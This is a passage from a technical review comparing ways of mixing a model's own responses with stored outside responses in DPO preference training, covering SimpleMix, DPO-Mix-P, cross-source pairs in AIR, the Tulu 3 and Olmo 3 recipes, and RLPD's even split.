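Outside responses might help simply because they make the training data more varied. Li and Khashabi tested this by making Llama's own responses more varied. They either raised the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, or asked the model for an answer unlike its previous ones.

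| Source of the pairs | AlpacaEval | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, temperature 1 | 26.9 | −9.4 |
| Llama, temperature 2 | 26.8 | −10.6 |
| Llama, temperature 3 | 26.2 | −10.8 |
| Llama, asked for a different answer | 21.4 | −10.8 |
| SimpleMix | 29.4 | −3.4 |

None of these methods matched the mixture, and asking for different answers left the model worse than before training. The more varied responses also scored lower on the reward model. The test therefore shows that added variety is not enough when quality falls, but varied responses of equal quality might still help. It also does not show how much of the mixture's higher reward comes from its outside half, because Li and Khashabi do not report the reward of Llama's responses at their usual temperature of 0.7.

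Their filtering tests also suggest that quality matters. They ranked the UltraFeedback pairs separately by the total reward of the two responses, their probability under the initial model, the gap between their rewards, and how dissimilar they were, then trained Llama on the top 10% to 50% of each ranking. Ranking by total reward worked best at every size except 50%. Li and Khashabi then mixed the top 40% of UltraFeedback by total reward with an equal number of initial-model pairs, which worked better than the unfiltered mixture.

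The result is relevant to WPO, which weights pairs by how likely the model would be to write them. If a developer can spare some stored pairs, discarding the worst ones seems to work better than discarding the least likely ones.

### What the more complicated methods mix

SimpleMix beat HyPO and DPO-Mix-P in all four AlpacaEval comparisons, but neither combines the same kinds of data as SimpleMix. HyPO trains on stored pairs and uses fresh responses only for its KL penalty, without labels. DPO-Mix-P uses no stored responses.

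DPO-Mix-P comes from Shi, Zhou and Du (2024), who studied in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* how the choice of pairs affects the speed of training. The average push on a pair is the difference between the true preference probability and the one that the policy implies,

$$\sigma(\text{true reward difference})-\sigma(\text{margin}).$$

The sigmoid is steep near zero and flattens away from it, so the same error in the margin produces a weaker push when the pair's true difference is large. A margin that is 0.2 too low produces a push of 0.050 if the true difference is 0, but only 0.010 if it is 3, so the policy corrects the second error five times more slowly.

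DPO-Mix-P compensates by drawing lopsided pairs more often. It samples a pair with margin $d$ in proportion to

$$2+e^{d}+e^{-d}.$$

This is 4 for a margin of 0 and 18.5 for a margin of 2.8, which nearly cancels the difference in push. Combining two kinds of sampling produces these proportions. Drawing both responses uniformly gives the 2. Drawing one response from a distribution tilted towards what the policy now favours, and the other from a distribution tilted the opposite way, gives the exponentials.

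Shi and colleagues prove limits on the largest error in a reward difference after $T$ updates, assuming a finite list of responses, rewards between 0 and 1, and exact gradients. The error is at most $0.588^T$ with uniform sampling and $0.611^{2^T-1}$ with DPO-Mix-P, which after five updates is 0.07 and 0.0000002. With noisy gradients, they prove only that the error shrinks to a level set by the noise.

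A real model cannot sample uniformly from all possible texts, so the practical version stays close to the policy. Some pairs contain two ordinary responses from it. In the others, the two responses come from distributions proportional to

$$\pi_\theta^{3/2}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{-1/2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \pi_\theta^{1/2}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{1/2}.$$

The first distribution exaggerates what the policy has learned, and the second moves the policy halfway back to the initial model. In the multiplication example, the optimal policy gives response A with probability 0.53, compared with 0.69 under the first distribution and 0.35 under the second.

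Shi and colleagues ran three rounds of training on two sets of prompts, with new responses in each round for the methods that refresh responses. On the first set, the final model beat the reference model on 80.7% of test prompts, compared with 78.3% for DPO on the policy's own latest responses and 73.3% for DPO on initial-model responses. On the second set, the figures were 84.4%, 83.5% and 79.0%. Most of the gain over DPO on initial-model responses came from refreshing the responses. On the second set, the rest of the gain is within the variation between runs. The same reward model labelled the pairs and judged the results.

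In Li and Khashabi's comparison, SimpleMix was the only method that learned from both offline labelled pairs and labelled pairs of fresh responses. Its lead is evidence that combining the two is useful. It is weaker evidence that simple mixing methods beat complicated ones, since one could also use HyPO's penalty or DPO-Mix-P's sampler with the same mixed pairs.

### Mixing within a pair

SimpleMix never pairs the model's own response with an outside one. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested such mixed pairs in *AIR*, a study of how to build preference datasets. They started from Tulu-3-8B-SFT and collected eight responses to each prompt, four from that model and four from other open models. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored every response from 0 to 9.

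In one experiment, He and colleagues built training sets of 30,000 pairs in different ways, keeping the distribution of score gaps the same. In one set, every pair contained one response by the model and one from outside. Averaged over several benchmarks, the model trained on this set scored 1.38 points higher than when trained on outside responses alone and 2.56 points higher than when trained on its own responses alone. These mixed pairs also worked best when the researchers replaced the scoring model with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct.

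Both methods take half of the responses from each source, but the pairs have different effects in DPO training. Pairs from a single source strengthen some of the model's own habits over others, or favor the better of two outside responses. A cross-source pair moves probability between the model's way of answering and the outside source's, so its label also carries information about the sources, which can help or misdirect training.

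He and colleagues showed that it can mislead badly by keeping the half-and-half composition but always putting the model's response on the same side of the pair.

| Arrangement | Arena-Hard | WildBench | LiveBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 13.8 | 12.5 | 24.3 | 16.9 |
| Either side can be chosen | 34.7 | 28.0 | 25.5 | 29.4 |
| Model's response always chosen | 27.6 | 22.0 | 20.5 | 23.4 |
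| Model's response always rejected | 15.9 | 12.4 | 19.3 | 15.9 |

When authorship predicts the label perfectly, the model can lower the loss by recognising its own style, without learning what makes an answer good. He et al. suggest this explains both failures. In the last row, training also keeps lowering the probability of the model's own text, and nearly all the benefit of training disappears.

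This seems to contradict Pan and colleagues' half-fresh arrangement, which also used the policy's own responses as the rejected ones and worked well with the same starting model. The difference may be due to when the rejected responses were generated. Pan and colleagues drew them from the current policy, so the downward pushes cancelled on average. He and colleagues used a fixed set of low-scoring responses from the initial model, and pushes on a fixed set do not cancel once the policy has changed.

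Cross-source pairs may therefore be risky for a weak model. If outside responses win most of the comparisons, the dataset moves closer to the arrangement in the last row, even if nobody intended it. Zephyr, for instance, lost most of its comparisons with UltraFeedback in Sun and colleagues' test. To avoid this imbalance, a developer could select pairs so that each source wins about equally often, or mix whole pairs instead.

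The gain from cross-source pairs was also smaller in a carefully built dataset of 14,000 pairs, which He and colleagues improved step by step. Requiring the two responses in each pair to come from different sources raised the average by 0.65 points, from 43.96 to 44.61, while the previous step, requiring higher-scoring responses, had raised it by 1.36. But if the earlier dataset drew its pairs at random from the same eight responses, about 57% of them already crossed sources, so the 0.65-point gain may understate the full effect.

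### Mixtures in open training recipes

Developers of open models have published mixtures with very unequal proportions. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes the training of the Tulu models, including the one that Li and Khashabi used, as did He and colleagues. For each prompt, the developers collected responses from a pool of models. GPT-4o rated each response for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and adherence to instructions, and the response with the highest average rating became the chosen response.

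One study compared three sets of pairs on the same prompts. The first contained only outside responses. In the second, which the study calls "strictly on-policy", each pair had one response from the initial model and one from outside. The third combined the first two so that every model supplied an equal share of the responses. Adding the initial model's responses improved the average benchmark score. This supports He and colleagues' finding more than Li and Khashabi's, because the "strictly on-policy" set has the same structure as the cross-source pairs in *AIR*.

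The final recipe contains 19,444 of these cross-source pairs and 96,911 outside pairs on the same type of prompt. The cross-source pairs make up 17% of this part of the data and 7% of the 271,409 pairs that trained the 8-billion-parameter model. Only one response in each pair is the model's own, so the model's share of the responses is half of each percentage. The developers chose the mix by testing combinations of datasets rather than by varying the model's share, so their choice is not evidence that a small share is best.

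Their other tests suggest that the choice of prompts matters too. Adding new prompts improved the results, but recombining UltraFeedback's responses to turn 64,000 pairs into 383,000 did not. This matters for mixing because adding initial-model pairs on old prompts also increases the number of pairs without adding prompts. The final mix beat UltraFeedback by 3.3 points for the 70-billion-parameter model but only 1.8 for the smaller one. The developers suspect that most of UltraFeedback's responses come from models weaker than the larger Tulu, so an outside source may lose value as the model being trained improves.

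*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a later family of open models, describes a mixture of two kinds of outside pairs. A GPT model judged the responses in the first kind, while the second used a rule called delta learning to pair a stronger model's response with a weaker model's. Each kind improved different skills, and using both combined the gains. Mixing can thus help without any responses from the model being trained. Some of SimpleMix's benefit might likewise come from combining two differently built datasets, regardless of who wrote the responses. Li and Khashabi could have tested this by comparing SimpleMix with a mixture of UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2 that had the same number of pairs.

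*Olmo 3* also reports that replacing an older pool of models with better ones brought no improvement at first, because all the responses were now so good that the chosen and rejected ones hardly differed. Filtering stored pairs for quality, as Li and Khashabi recommend, could therefore stop helping if it removes the contrast within pairs.

### Where the equal split came from

Li and Khashabi also varied the shares while keeping the total number of UltraFeedback pairs fixed. Equal shares gave the highest AlpacaEval score for both models. Li and Khashabi note that this result agrees with older work on simulated robots. The error bars showed no clear relationship between the mixture and how much the results varied.

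*Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (Ball, Smith and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method called RLPD. An agent learns to control a robot hand, walk, or find its way through a maze, with access to recordings of earlier attempts. Half of each training batch comes from those recordings and half from the agent's own experience so far. Ball and colleagues call this symmetric sampling and credit a 2012 paper by Ross and Bagnell with a similar scheme.

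Symmetric sampling, which draws half of each batch from recordings and half from new experience, prevents a large set of recordings from crowding out the new experience. If the recordings contain a million steps and the agent has taken 10,000, uniform sampling from a shared buffer would make new experience about 1% of the batch. Ball and colleagues found that adding a large amount of mediocre data to a uniformly sampled buffer helped early on but limited later improvement, and that symmetric sampling avoided that limit. It also worked with only 22 human demonstrations.

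The exact share of recordings did not appear to matter much. Lowering it to 25% slightly improved the final result on one walking task, but made learning slower and less reliable on tasks with rare rewards. An even split was the best compromise among speed, reliability and final performance. Later work has tried to improve on this default. *ROAD* (2026) adjusts the share during training, and *Active Advantage-Aligned Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) criticises the fixed split for ignoring how useful each example is.

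RLPD's agreement with SimpleMix means less than it seems to. In RLPD, the agent keeps adding new experience to its half of the data, whereas in SimpleMix the initial model writes its half once. RLPD also learns from numerical rewards for single actions, using a network that predicts future rewards. It needed changes to that network to train stably, and DPO has no such network.

### Is one half a general optimum?

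The table lists the shares that these studies tested or used.

| Study | What the share measures | Model's or agent's own share | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Khashabi | Whole pairs | 0 to 100% | 50% |
| He and colleagues | Responses | 0, 50 and 100%, and a low mixture | 50% |
| Pan and colleagues | Data in the training set | 0, 10 and 20% | 10%, with 20% almost equal |
| *Tulu 3* | Pairs with one response by the model | 7% of the final mix | Share not varied |
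| Ball and colleagues | Steps of experience | Several, including 0, 50 and 75% | 50%, by a small margin |

Only Li and Khashabi varied the share of whole pairs across the full range, and they used one dataset and one test. For Llama, the equal mixture and the worst single source differed by 2.1 points. Distinguishing a 50% share from a 30% or 70% share would require detecting a fraction of that difference, and AlpacaEval's random error is too large for that. Pan and colleagues did not go above 20% because they expected a high share to make training unstable, so their result does not contradict the others.

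The best share probably also depends on how good each source is. Li and Khashabi's two sources were about equally good on their own. Combining sources resembles averaging two noisy measurements, where equal weights are best if both are equally reliable. If one measurement has three times the error variance of the other, it should get a quarter of the weight. By analogy, a model like Phi-2, which gained almost nothing from its own responses in Sun and colleagues' experiments, would probably need mostly outside pairs. Mathematics with a verifier might favour the model's own responses.

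The range of models tested is narrow. Li and Khashabi, He and colleagues, Pan and colleagues, and the *Tulu 3* developers all ran experiments on the same 8-billion-parameter Tulu model. Their judges were mostly other language models, which have their own biases. He and colleagues got better results using a general model as a judge than using a specialised reward model that scored higher on a standard test of judges. Li and Khashabi used that reward model for all their labels.

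Tuning may matter more than the share of each kind of data in the mixture. Li and Khashabi tried several values of $\beta$ and the learning rate in early tests, then used one setting for every method, which they concede may not have been the best for each. Pan and colleagues started from the same Tulu model and scored 36.5 on AlpacaEval using only stored pairs, made from the best and worst of five responses, compared with 20.6 for the SimpleMix model. The two groups' scores for the starting model differ by four points, so the results are not strictly comparable, but the 15.9-point gap between the trained models is several times larger.

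Li and Khashabi also did not compare the equal mixture with ordinary online DPO. Their closest test was DPO-Mix-P, which samples from the changing policy but through altered distributions. Lanchantin and colleagues' online DPO took the same Llama model to a much higher AlpacaEval score than SimpleMix did, but the prompts, reward models and training length differed, so this does not prove that online DPO would beat the mixture under equal conditions. *Apertus 1.5* compares ways of combining offline with online DPO, but it uses a Llama model as the AlpacaEval judge, so its scores are not comparable with these. If refreshing the model's half of the pairs made them more useful, as the earlier experiments suggest, the best share for stored pairs could well fall below one half.
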